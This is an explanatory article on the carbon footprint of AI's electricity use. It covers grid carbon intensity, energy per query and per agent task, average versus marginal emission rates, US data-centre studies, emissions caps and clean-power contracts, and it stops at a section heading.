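# AI's energy footprint and the decarbonisation of electricity

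## What determines the carbon footprint of AI's electricity use?

The carbon footprint of AI's electricity use is the amount of greenhouse gases that power plants emit to supply the computers that run AI. These computers are housed in data centres, which are buildings or campuses of computers that store and process data. Some data centres run almost nothing but AI, while many others also handle web hosting, video streaming and business software. Companies use the computers to train AI models, which means adjusting the models' internal parameters using large amounts of data, and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference.

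A data centre powered by the public grid emits very little on site. The emissions from its electricity use occur at power plants, and the amount depends on which plants run. A company can therefore double its electricity use and still emit less than before if its supply becomes clean enough, or emit more without using more if its supply becomes dirtier. In public arguments about AI and the climate, people often focus either on how fast AI's demand for power is growing or on how fast low-carbon plants are replacing coal and gas. The underlying question is whether AI's energy footprint can be judged by itself, or only together with the state and direction of the power system.

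### Power, energy and emissions

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. A large data centre draws many megawatts (MW, millions of watts), and the largest planned campuses will draw gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. A million kWh make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a billion make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for a country's electricity use. Emissions are measured in grams or tonnes of CO2-equivalent, which converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

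Carbon intensity connects energy with emissions. It is the mass of greenhouse gas that a power supply emits per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2-equivalent per kWh. For any period,

operating emissions = electricity used × carbon intensity.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) shows operating emissions as the area of a rectangle, with electricity use as its width and carbon intensity as its height. Operating emissions exclude embodied emissions, which come from making the chips and buildings.

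A grid's carbon intensity depends on its generation mix, the shares of coal, gas, nuclear, wind, solar, hydro and other sources in its supply. A grid that gets half its electricity from gas plants emitting 400 g per kWh and half from wind farms that emit nothing while they run has a carbon intensity of 200 g per kWh. Carbon intensity varies widely between real grids. Xie and colleagues cite about 7 g per kWh for Sweden, which relies mainly on hydro, nuclear and wind power; 43 g for France, where nuclear plants dominate; and 554 g for Poland, where coal is still the largest source.

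A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 GWh of electricity over the 8,760 hours in a year. That electricity causes about 6,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year at Sweden's carbon intensity, about 38,000 at France's and about 485,000 at Poland's. The emissions differ by a factor of almost 80 even though the building, chips and software are the same.

Data centres rarely draw their full capacity all year. Xie and colleagues identified AI-oriented data centres with 13.8 GW of capacity in 2024 and estimated that they used 57.2 TWh, an average draw of about 6.5 GW. New sites fill with servers gradually, and servers do not run continuously at full load. Estimating annual emissions from an announced capacity in gigawatts therefore also requires an estimate of how many hours the machines will run and at what load.

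The country figures also depend on how emissions are counted. They come from the European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emission intensity of electricity generation, country level*, which gives early estimates for 2024 and counts only the share of heat-and-power plants' emissions attributed to electricity. Climatiq, a supplier of emissions data, explains that the agency's method gives nuclear and renewable power an emission factor of zero, which omits emissions from their construction and fuel supply. Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* gives about 21 g per kWh for electricity consumed in Sweden in 2025, three times the agency's value, and 677 g for Poland. With these figures, the 100 MW site would emit about 19,000 tonnes in Sweden and 593,000 in Poland, or about 32 times as much in Poland, compared with almost 80 times as much using the agency's figures.

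Most electricity comes from grids nearer to Poland's end of the scale. *Electricity 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a world average of 435 g per kWh in 2025, with 170 g in the European Union, 530 g in China and 695 g in India. These figures count only carbon dioxide. At the world average, the 100 MW site would emit about 381,000 tonnes a year. Emissions also vary within countries. Xie and colleagues report a range of 110 to 514 g per kWh across regional grids in the United States.

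### How a grid supplies a data centre

A grid connects many power plants to many users through shared wires, and a market or a grid operator decides from hour to hour which plants run. Plants are usually called on in order of running cost, the cost of generating one more kilowatt-hour from an existing plant. Wind and solar farms come first because they burn no fuel. Nuclear plants, whose fuel is cheap, usually follow. Coal and gas plants come next, in an order that depends on fuel prices and any charge for carbon, and the plants that are most expensive to run operate only in the few hours of highest demand. Hydro plants with reservoirs are an exception, because their owners can hold water back for the hours when power is worth most.

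This ranking reflects carbon emissions only where a government has put a price on them. In 2026, for example, the conflict in the Middle East temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices rose sharply in Asia and Europe. The IEA (2026) reported in its mid-year electricity forecast that several countries in both regions then burned more coal in place of gas. A data centre on one of those grids could have had a larger carbon footprint that year even if its electricity use had not changed.

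Supply must also match demand at every moment. When users take more power than plants provide, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects plants and users, and a blackout can follow. Operators therefore keep some plants and batteries ready to respond within seconds. AI makes balancing supply and demand harder than ordinary computing does because, according to the IEA, server load at AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

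The hour at which a data centre uses power matters as well as the place, because supply and demand have to balance continuously. Some grids now have more power at midday than they can absorb. In the first half of 2026, wholesale prices were negative in about 20% of hours in California and South Australia and in 17% of hours in Spain, meaning producers paid others to take their electricity. One more kilowatt-hour of demand in such an hour may use solar power that would otherwise be wasted, while on a still evening it may make a gas plant burn more fuel. The emissions from one more unit of demand, called the marginal emission rate, can therefore be well above or below the average rate in the worked example.

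No one can trace power through a shared grid from a particular plant to a particular user, because electricity spreads over all the available paths according to their electrical resistance. A contract between a data centre and a wind farm 300 kilometres away determines who pays whom but doesn't direct the wind farm's output to the data centre. Analysts can estimate the mix that reaches a region by following the flows across its borders. For Poland in 2025, Electricity Maps gives 713 g per kWh for the power the country generates and 677 g for the power it consumes, some of which comes from cleaner neighbours. Within a region, though, matching users to plants requires an accounting convention. Xie and colleagues assign the regional average to every user of grid power, even one with a purchase contract, and make an exception only for a plant that physically supplies the site.

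### How much electricity data centres and AI use

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), an IEA special report published in April 2026, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025. That was about 1.7% of world consumption of 28,600 TWh. Data centres used 17% more electricity than in 2024, while total world demand grew by 3% (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). In Spencer and Singh's central projection, data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in demand up to then.

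These global shares are small because they average over places with hardly any data centres. Spencer and Singh find that data centres use as much as 20–30% of all electricity in the regions where they cluster. About half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. The carbon footprint therefore depends far more on the generation mix of a few regions, including Virginia and Texas, than on the world average.

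AI accounts for a minority of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, but for most of the growth in their consumption. The IEA defines AI-focused data centres as those with large numbers of servers built around specialised AI chips, and their consumption rose by 50% in 2025. Spencer and Singh expect it to more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), which presents the same IEA analysis, gives growth of 40% for conventional sites over the same period. Together, these figures imply that AI-focused sites used roughly 140 TWh in 2025, a little under 30% of the total.

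Other estimates define AI's electricity use differently. The research company Gartner forecasts that AI servers will use 31% of 565 TWh in 2026, or about 175 TWh (cited in Bahi, 2026, *TokWatt*). Xie and colleagues' figure of 57.2 TWh for 2024 is lower than the roughly 90 TWh implied by the IEA's growth rates, unsurprisingly, since they included a site only where public evidence linked it to AI. None of these figures is strictly the electricity that AI uses, because sites built for AI also do other work and ordinary sites run some AI. A figure for "data centres" is therefore a poor proxy for AI today, but it will become a better one if AI-focused sites reach half of the total by 2030.

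### Energy per query and per agent task

The published company figures for the energy used by a single text query are very small. In 2025 Google measured 0.24 watt-hours (Wh, thousandths of a kWh) for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for about two minutes. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, in an article republished by Skeptical Science as *The real energy use of agentic AI*, writes that such reassuring figures seem hard to reconcile with credible estimates that AI data centres will use around 12% of US electricity by 2030.

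The carbon footprint of AI's electricity use depends largely on what people use AI to do. Bahi gathered 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them all to include the AI chips, the rest of the server, and the building's cooling and power conversion. The table gives the middle values and the carbon dioxide that each task would cause at the world average of 435 g per kWh.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | CO2 at world average (g) |
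|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 0.15 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 0.5 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 1.3 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 2.0 |
| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 54 |
| One task for an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 | 65 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 935 |

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. On Bahi's values, one such job uses about 440 times the energy of a short chat answer. The chat value is much more trustworthy than the agent value, because five independent estimates for ordinary commercial systems fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The agent value has a single source, and all the agent figures in the database come from two people's logs of their own use. Spencer and Singh, who count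 only the AI chips and assume a modest job of four to six model calls, estimate 7.6 Wh, or 50 Wh when the model writes out its reasoning first. Even their lower figure is about 150 times their estimate for a plain text answer from the same model.

Agents use so much partly because they process far more text. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent rereads its growing record of the job at every step. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on running agents when and where power is cleaner, cites a figure from earlier work of 33.8 Wh for one long prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, with 10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out. Five such prompts would use more than Bahi's 150 Wh.

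Agents can also use more energy per token. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. A busy server spreads its power draw across many simultaneous requests, whereas a lone agent leaves the chips idle each time it runs a tool. This figure comes from one experimental setup, and a commercial service that interleaves the work of many agents would presumably waste less.

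AI's total electricity use depends on the number of tasks of each kind and the energy each one takes, so it can be large even if a single query uses little. Spencer and Singh calculate that ten billion text queries a day, roughly the volume of all internet searches, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each, less than 1% of what data centres use. Agent tasks use much more energy. Someone who asks for twenty short answers a day uses about 7 Wh, and adding a single agent task raises that to about 157 Wh. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, they would draw 63 GW on average, or 550 TWh a year, more than all data centres used in 2025. Bahi offers this as an illustration of scale, not a forecast.

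Total electricity consumption can also grow while each task uses less energy. According to Spencer and Singh, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, and Google reported a 33-fold fall for its median text prompt in the year to May 2025. But over the past year, the main providers reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue, and people moved towards reasoning models, video and agents. Greater efficiency encourages some of that extra use, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. As a result, consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025.

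People outside the companies cannot yet calculate AI's total electricity use by adding up its parts. Spencer and Singh point out that no company that has published an energy figure per query has also said how it will divide its planned capacity between training, video, agents and other work. Most per-query figures also leave out training, and many leave out idle reserve machines. These figures are useful for comparing tasks but are a poor guide to the industry's total consumption.

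The emissions from an AI task equal the electricity it uses multiplied by the carbon intensity of that electricity. A 150 Wh agent task causes about 1 g of CO2-equivalent in Sweden, at 7 g per kWh, and about 83 g in Poland, at 554 g per kWh. A short chat answer in Poland causes about 0.2 g, less than the agent task in Sweden, so a large task on a clean grid can cause more emissions than a small task on a more carbon-intensive one.

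### Two senses of judging the footprint apart

A meter at a data centre records how much electricity AI uses, whichever plants are running, but the carbon footprint can't be calculated without information about the grid. Emissions equal the electricity used multiplied by its carbon intensity, and the meter measures only the electricity. The same 876 GWh could result in 6,000 tonnes of emissions or 485,000, depending on which plants generate it.

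An analyst can judge whether a data centre's emissions are acceptable using the grid's current carbon intensity, without considering how the grid is changing. The IEA forecasts that average carbon intensity in the European Union will fall from 170 g per kWh in 2025 to 90 g in 2030. At those averages, a 100 MW data centre's annual emissions would fall from about 149,000 tonnes to 79,000 without any reduction in its electricity use. Someone who judges the site by its first year can therefore reach the opposite verdict from someone who considers its whole working life. They may disagree further if the data centre's demand affects which power plants other companies build or close.

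## How much carbon does one more kilowatt-hour for AI cause?

The carbon intensities given so far are averages, calculated by dividing a grid's total emissions by the electricity it supplied. Multiplying this average by a data centre's consumption gives the data centre a share of the grid's emissions. It doesn't show how much lower emissions would be if the data centre had never opened, because power plants don't all respond to a change in demand. A nuclear plant or wind farm usually generates as much as it can whether or not the data centre is there, and a gas or coal plant supplies the extra electricity the data centre needs.

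### Four rates on an invented grid

Suppose a grid supplies 1,000 MWh in one hour. Clean plants generate 600 MWh and emit nothing while they run, and gas plants generate 400 MWh at 400 g per kWh, which comes to 160 tonnes of CO2. Then

average rate = total emissions ÷ total electricity = 160 t ÷ 1,000 MWh = 160 g per kWh.

A new data centre then uses another 100 MWh in the same hour. The clean plants have nothing more to give, so the gas plants raise their output to 500 MWh and emit 200 tonnes. The short-run marginal rate is the change in emissions per unit of added demand while the set of plants stays the same:

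short-run marginal rate = (200 t − 160 t) ÷ 100 MWh = 400 g per kWh.

In an hour when wind power would otherwise go to waste, the short-run rate is zero. If that happens in one hour out of ten, a data centre that runs constantly has an average short-run rate of 360 g per kWh over the year.

A data centre may run for twenty years, which gives investors time to react. Developers may build wind and solar farms to supply it, a utility may build a gas plant, or the owner of an old coal plant may put off closing it. The long-run marginal rate includes these reactions:

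long-run marginal rate = (emissions over the years with the added demand − emissions without it) ÷ added electricity.

On the invented grid, the rate depends on which plants supply the added electricity. If new wind and solar farms supply 70% and gas plants supply 30%, the rate is 120 g per kWh, which is below the average. If gas supplies everything, the rate stays at 400 g. If a coal plant that emits 900 g per kWh stays open to supply half and gas supplies the rest, the rate rises to 650 g.

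Some governments also cap the total emissions of power plants and factories. Each plant must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and the government issues a limited number of allowances. The gas plants on the invented grid would need 40 more allowances to serve the data centre. If the cap is fixed and binding, some other plant or factory must then emit 40 tonnes less, so

rate under a cap = (change in allowances used + change in emissions outside the cap) ÷ added electricity = 0.

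| Rate | Value on the invented grid (g per kWh) | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 160 | Dividing a year's emissions among users |
| Short-run marginal | 400, or 0 when clean power would go to waste | Choosing when or where to run a job this week |
| Long-run marginal | 120, 400 or 650, depending on which plants open or stay open | Deciding whether to build a data centre |
| Under a binding cap | 0, if the cap is fixed and covers every source | Either decision, where such a cap exists |

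A developer's day of work with coding agents uses about 2.15 kWh. That comes to 344 g of CO2 at this grid's average emissions rate and 860 g at its usual short-run rate.

Which marginal rate to use depends mainly on how long the extra demand will last. *Energy Emissions Accounting Methods*, a study of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, says short-run rates suit passing changes, such as extra air conditioning on a hot day, while long-run rates capture the effects of new, large and fairly constant loads. Gagnon and Cole (2022), in *Planning for the evolution of the electric grid*, suggest that five years is probably long enough to warrant a long-run rate in most of the United States, because utilities plan about that far ahead. One more agent task this evening uses servers and power plants that already exist, so the short-run rate fits. If a company builds a new campus because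 millions of people run such tasks every evening, the long-run rate fits the campus's demand.

### Average and marginal rates in the United States

Average and marginal rates can also move in opposite directions. *Why marginal CO2 emissions are not decreasing for US electricity* (Holland, Kotchen and colleagues, 2022) found that average emissions per kWh in the United States fell by 28% between 2010 and 2019, while the short-run marginal rate rose by 7%. The study used regression on hourly demand and emissions data from each of the country's three large interconnected grids to estimate how much emissions changed with demand, after removing the usual pattern of the month and the hour of day. The marginal rate rose by 6% in the eastern grid and 15% in the western one, and showed no clear trend in Texas.

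Most of the divergence comes from coal. In those years coal generation fell by 48%, gas generation rose by 58%, and wind and solar grew from 2% to 9% of supply, all of which lowered average emissions per kilowatt-hour. Coal plants had traditionally run day and night, while gas plants adjusted their output to demand. As gas became cheap, coal plants did more of the adjusting, so an extra kilowatt-hour more often came from coal. Coal plants also burn more fuel per unit of output when they run below capacity.

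By 2019 the national average was about 390 g per kWh and the marginal rate was 591 g. Using the average would have understated the immediate emissions from a new load by about a third.

These national estimates stop in 2019, and the newer evidence is regional. In New England, the average emissions rate fell from 287 g per kWh in 2023 to 271 g in 2024, according to *Carbon emissions from New England power generation relatively unchanged* (2025) by ISO-NE, the region's grid operator. The region's power plants still emitted 1% more CO2 in 2024 because they generated more electricity. The average rate can therefore fall while total emissions rise, and it does not show the marginal rate.

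PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, is the more important region for data centres. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026) modelled how PJM's power plants respond when a data centre raises or lowers its demand, using eleven months of data from 2025. The plants that respond fall into three groups, with median emission rates of about 380, 570–610 and 900 g per kWh. The lowest figure is typical of efficient gas plants and the highest of coal plants. Coal plants were thus still responding to extra demand in 2025 on the grid with the largest cluster of data centres, but this doesn't show whether the national marginal rate has risen or fallen since 2019.

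A marginal rate describes the effect of a very small change in demand, but a large data centre can use up one plant's spare capacity and then draw on another plant, which may burn a different fuel. *One number per hour is not enough* found that published rates, which give one number for each place and hour, misstated the emissions from a 1 GW change in demand by more than 10% in 60–83% of hours, depending on the month. The error is smaller for smaller sites. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) added a 200 MW load to a grid model at 1,000 random combinations of place and hour, and total emissions rose by 14% more than the marginal rates predicted. For a campus of a gigawatt or more, it is safer to simulate the whole grid with and without the campus than to multiply its consumption by a published rate.

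### How much new power plants change the answer

Holland and colleagues applied their rate of 591 g per kWh to a target of making half of new US vehicles electric by 2030. Gagnon, Bistline and colleagues (2022) replied in *Short-run marginal emission rates omit important impacts of electric-sector interventions*, and their point matters equally for data centres. They pointed out that the 591 g rate applies to a fixed set of power plants. Using long-run rates, which allow for the plants that investors would build to charge the cars, they estimated 286–336 g, or 200–286 g if drivers charged mostly in the daytime, when new solar farms could serve them.

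The long-run figures are roughly half the short-run one, but they come from projections made in 2021, which assume that developers can build wind and solar farms wherever demand makes them profitable. Unlike a fleet of cars, a data centre also draws power all night, when solar farms produce nothing.

Gagnon and Cole had earlier tested all three rates using a computer model that projects which power plants US companies will build and close. In the model, they added 31 patterns of demand to the grid in 2024, some mainly by day and others mainly by night, and compared emissions over the next 20 years with predictions based on each rate. Most of the added loads caused between 200 and 500 g per kWh, and the highest caused 644 g. One load reduced emissions, which can happen because solar farms built to serve an afternoon load also displace fossil power at other times.

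The typical error (root mean square) was 131 g per kWh for the long-run rate, 201 g for the average rate and 476 g for the short-run rate. The short-run rate overstated the emissions of every load, because using it meant assuming that the gas and coal plants of 2024 would keep serving the added demand for two decades. Recalculating it from the grid projected for the whole period reduced the error only to 376 g.

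The average rate did better than the short-run one by luck. It wrongly attributed part of the new supply to hydro and nuclear plants and underestimated the share from new wind and solar, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Gagnon and Cole warn that this might not happen in another country or decade. Their test also favours the long-run rate, because the same model produced both that rate and the outcomes used to test it. The test shows that ignoring new construction causes large errors if investors respond to new demand as the model assumes. Whether they respond that way to AI's demand depends on how fast developers can build and connect new plants.

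### Two studies of American data centres

Two recent studies use large inventories of actual sites to estimate the harm from US data centres. The Harvard-led *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covered 403 hyperscale data centres between May 2024 and April 2025. These are the very large sites that cloud companies run or rent. The researchers checked the buildings against aerial images. They then multiplied each site's electrical capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed average load of 48–70%, which gave a total of 68–99 TWh of electricity.

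To estimate emissions from electricity use, they assigned each site to the organisation that balances supply and demand in its area, and assumed that every power plant there served the site in proportion to its annual output. For example, they counted a plant that generates 10% of an area's electricity as supplying 10% of the data centre's. They left out power purchase agreements. They estimated emissions of 37–54 million tonnes of CO2, with a central estimate of 45 million tonnes, and a carbon intensity of 545 g per kWh, which they put at 48% above the US average.

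The study's carbon intensity looks too high. It gives 535 g per kWh for PJM, with a generation mix of 13.8% coal, 45.5% gas and about 40% nuclear and renewables. At typical rates of 1,000 g per kWh for coal and 400 g for gas, that mix would emit about 320 g per kWh. Dividing the same emissions by the output of the fossil plants alone gives about 535 g, and the study's methods section labels its PJM figure a "combustion" intensity. The study may therefore have left clean generation out of the denominator, which would also explain its figure of 440 g for Oregon, a state rich in hydro power. If so, its own national mix implies roughly 300 g per kWh and 25 million tonnes in the central case, and the finding that hyperscale sites use dirtier power than the average no longer holds.

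Muller's 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, covers far more sites and expresses the harm in money. The roughly 2,800 data centres it covers, including 121 cryptocurrency mines, together used about 250 TWh in 2025. Muller multiplied each site's consumption by the emissions per kWh of its region, then put a price on each ton of pollution. Muller priced carbon dioxide at about $190 a ton, a US government estimate of the lasting damage that one ton does to the climate. For soot and the gases that form it, Muller used a model that traces pollution across the country to the people who breathe it and puts a value on early deaths.

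The total for 2025 is $24.6 billion, of which greenhouse gases account for about 80%. Sites in Virginia and Texas cause 30% of it. Assuming a carbon price of $50 a ton reduces the total to $9.9 billion, while assuming a higher average load at the sites raises it to $33.6 billion. Muller attributes $3.7 billion to AI by assuming that AI uses 15% of data-centre electricity. IEA figures imply that the share for AI-focused sites worldwide was a little under 30% in 2025, which would give about $7 billion by the same method.

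Muller prices each ton of pollution at its marginal damage, the harm done by one more ton, but does not measure the effect of one more kilowatt-hour. The emissions per kilowatt-hour are regional averages, calculated by dividing all the emissions of a region's plants by all their output, clean plants included. Both studies therefore estimate data centres' share of existing pollution rather than how much pollution would disappear without them.

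Muller also applies the method to planned data centres, which would use another 210 TWh and cause damage of about $21 billion a year. The average rate is less reliable for these sites because their effect depends on which plants raise their output or open to serve them. The $21 billion is best read as the damage the sites would be assigned if the grid kept its 2025 mix while supplying them.

### Is any one user the marginal user?

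Some people object that marginal rates single out new users unfairly. The data centre was the last to arrive on the invented grid, but its electricity is no different from anyone else's. If a steel mill on the same grid cut its demand by 100 MWh, the gas plants would emit 40 tonnes less, just as they would if the data centre switched off. Every user is marginal in this sense, so none can be singled out as the marginal one. Corradi (2025), in *From power markets to reality*, an article for the data company Electricity Maps, makes a similar point by asking which of thousands of dishwashers caused a power plant to raise its output.

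The argument is right about dividing up emissions that already exist. With the data centre running, the invented grid supplies 1,100 MWh and emits 200 tonnes. Applying the marginal rate of 400 g per kWh to every user would assign them 440 tonnes, more than twice what the plants emit. Applying it only to new users would require a rule about who counts as new and for how long. Applying the average rate, now 182 g per kWh, to everyone accounts for exactly the 200 tonnes emitted and treats equal consumption equally.

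The argument fails when the question is whether to add demand. A company deciding whether to build the data centre has to compare the grid's emissions with and without it, and the difference is 40 tonnes. At the average rate, the company would report only 18 tonnes. The other 22 tonnes, or 55% of the increase, would appear in the accounts of the steel mill and the other customers, whose consumption hasn't changed. *One number per hour is not enough* found much the same on PJM, a real grid, where location-based accounting, which uses average rates, assigned other consumers 47–59% of the emissions caused by a change in a data centre's demand. The steel mill could also save 40 tonnes, but that doesn't make the data centre's effect any smaller. The mill's owner should therefore use the marginal rate too when deciding whether to expand or cut production.

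We can estimate the effect of switching on one dishwasher without knowing which dishwasher causes a power plant to raise its output. Suppose a gas plant raises its output only in steps of 10 MW and each dishwasher draws 1 kW. On average, one dishwasher in ten thousand triggers a 10 MW step, so the expected effect of switching on any one of them is 1 kW of extra gas power. A 100 MW data centre is large enough to trigger several steps by itself.

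The marginal-user argument exposes a real difficulty when several large loads arrive together. Suppose the invented grid has only 100 MWh of spare gas power, after which a coal plant at 900 g per kWh has to run, and two data centres using 100 MWh each open at once. Together they add 130 tonnes in the hour, 40 from gas and 90 from coal. Closing either one alone would save the 90 tonnes from coal, so the two separate savings add up to 180 tonnes, more than the data centres cause together. Physics doesn't determine which data centre runs on coal, so a regulator would have to assess the two as a group and then divide the 130 tonnes between them under an agreed rule.

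Researchers from different camps largely agree on when to use average and marginal rates. *Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025) recommends average rates for existing loads that cannot change and marginal rates for siting new ones. Guidi and colleagues, who used averages throughout, write that decisions on when or where to operate a new data centre need methods that model the change in total emissions. According to *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026), the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most large companies follow in reporting their emissions, also calls for marginal rates for actions that change electricity use.

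### Can anyone measure the marginal rate?

Even if the marginal rate is the right figure for this question, it can't be measured, because nobody can observe the same grid in the same hour both with and without a data centre. Every marginal rate therefore comes from a model. Corradi sees this as a reason not to use marginal rates for carbon accounting or for deciding when to run flexible loads.

Corradi's case rests partly on how grids operate. In a textbook market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand is the marginal plant, which serves the next unit of demand. In practice, power is traded a day ahead, again during the day and sometimes under contracts lasting years, and each market may have a different marginal plant. If a thousand electric cars start charging at once, a coal or gas plant can't respond within seconds, so the grid operator first draws on batteries and other reserves.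 Suppliers usually foresee a data centre's rising demand and buy power for it in several markets beforehand. Many markets also keep bids anonymous, so outsiders have to guess which plant was marginal.

The models also give different results. Corradi reports that a small change in how a model treats power flows between regions could shift its estimate of the marginal supply from mostly coal to mostly hydro. There is no true value to check against, so a buyer of such data cannot tell which model is right. Average rates, by contrast, are based on metered generation and cross-border flows that an auditor can verify.

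WattTime, a US non-profit that supplies marginal emissions data, had made the opposite case a few months earlier. In *The emissions risks of AI data center buildout*, Fassett (2025) argued that the climate effect of a data centre depends on which power plants respond to its demand, and that companies should choose sites accordingly. The article estimates the emissions caused by a 100 MW data centre running at 95% of capacity in four places. The rates in the last column are its tonnages divided by the 832 GWh that such a site uses in a year.

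| Location | CO2 caused (tonnes a year) | Implied rate (g per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 463,000 | 556 |
| Texas | 386,000 | 464 |
| Kansas | 358,000 | 430 |
| Northern California | 309,000 | 371 |

Muller's results for Virginia imply an average rate of about 390 g per kWh, so on Fassett's figures a new site there causes around 40% more CO2 than the average rate would suggest. Fassett uses the term "marginal emissions rate" for both existing plants that raise their output and new plants, without separating the two. If Fassett's figures mainly reflect existing plants, they may overstate the effect over a data centre's lifetime, for the reasons Gagnon and Cole found in their test.

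Both organisations have an interest in the dispute. Electricity Maps sells average data and stopped offering marginal data in 2024, while WattTime provides marginal data to companies and promotes its use. Corradi's objections are strongest against live signals meant to identify the marginal plant every few minutes. They are weaker against the method of Holland and colleagues, which does not require identifying a plant. Their regression measures how a whole grid's emissions moved with demand, including reserves, imports and anything else that responded. However, it can only describe past years and averages over many hours.

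Average rates suit company accounts because auditors can verify them, but they can be a poor guide to choosing a site, since even a precise share of existing emissions can be far from the change in emissions that a new site causes. A company choosing a site would do better to compare several marginal estimates and give little weight to small differences. Fassett's 17% difference between Virginia and Texas, for example, might not hold under a different model.

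### Added demand under an emissions cap

All the marginal rates above assume that nothing limits total emissions, but the European Union's Emissions Trading System caps them for power plants, heavy industry, flights within Europe and shipping. The number of new allowances falls each year. When a data centre opens in Germany and a gas plant burns more fuel to serve it, the plant's owner has to buy more allowances. This raises their price until some other emitter, perhaps a Polish coal plant or a Spanish cement works, finds it cheaper to cut its emissions than to buy allowances. If the cap is fixed, total emissions stay the same. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

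Under a rigid cap, a data centre would add nothing to the EU's total emissions, wherever in the EU it was built. The average rates in the last section gave a 100 MW site about 38,000 tonnes a year in France and 485,000 in Poland, and those figures are still reasonable estimates of each site's share of existing emissions. Other emitters and their customers would pay more for allowances or for cutting emissions.

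The EU's cap isn't rigid, partly because of its rules on surplus allowances. Emitters can save unused allowances for later years. When the surplus grows too large, the EU moves some allowances from auction into a reserve, and since 2023 it has cancelled those in the reserve above a set limit. If a data centre uses up part of the surplus today, fewer allowances go into the reserve and the EU later cancels fewer, so total emissions rise. If the EU would otherwise have cancelled 60% of the 40 allowances needed on the invented grid, the data centre adds 24 tonnes, or 240 g per kWh.

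The timing of the demand can reverse the result. If emitters expect data centres to push up allowance prices in the 2030s, they have a reason to save more allowances now. The larger surplus can lead the EU to cancel more allowances. The effect of an extra kilowatt-hour therefore depends on when it is used, how large the surplus is then and what emitters had expected.

Politicians can also change the cap. If AI's demand helps to make allowances very expensive, governments may be pressed to issue more of them or to slow the cap's decline. If they did, the data centres would have indirectly raised total emissions. Cheap allowances make the cap easier to tighten. No formula can predict these decisions, but treating the cap as fixed for a data centre's twenty-year life assumes that lawmakers will ignore allowance prices.

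A cap also doesn't limit emissions from plants outside it. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative caps power-plant emissions in several north-eastern US states, including three that are wholly or partly in PJM: Delaware, Maryland and New Jersey. In testimony to Maryland's legislature, the consultancy TCR modelled the PJM market for 2025 with and without those three states in the scheme. An allowance price of $20 per short ton made plants in those states more expensive to run, so plants elsewhere in PJM ran more, and total PJM emissions were 2.9 million short tons a year higher than without the cap. This is a single modelling exercise, and it tested the price of allowances, not a new data centre. But the same mechanism applies to added demand. A new data centre in Maryland can draw its extra power from uncapped plants in a neighbouring state, and its emissions then add to the total.

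The United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity and no national cap on power-plant emissions. For most new AI demand there, other emitters do not have to offset the added emissions by cutting their own, as they would under a fixed supply of allowances.

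## Can a company make its AI clean by buying clean power?

A company can buy clean power to cancel its data centre's emissions, but this works only if the purchase leads someone to generate extra clean power and that power replaces enough fossil generation. The emissions-reporting rules most companies follow require neither. Clancy (2026), in *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge*, reports that each year since 2023 Amazon has bought enough renewable energy to match its electricity use. Its grid-connected data centres still draw on the same mix of power plants as their neighbours.

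### Certificates and contracts

The owner of a wind or solar farm can sell both the electricity and a certificate for each megawatt-hour showing that it came from a clean plant. A company that buys a certificate and retires it, so that nobody can use it again, may count one megawatt-hour of its own consumption as clean. If a wind farm has been running for ten years, selling certificates gives its owner some extra income but rarely changes how much the farm generates.

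A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy the output of a particular plant, usually with its certificates. Banks lend more readily to a developer with a guaranteed buyer, so a contract signed before construction can determine whether the plant is built. The plant need not be near the buyer. Under a "virtual" agreement, the developer sells the electricity on its local market, while the buyer takes the certificates and pays or receives the difference between the market price and an agreed price.

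### Two figures for one data centre

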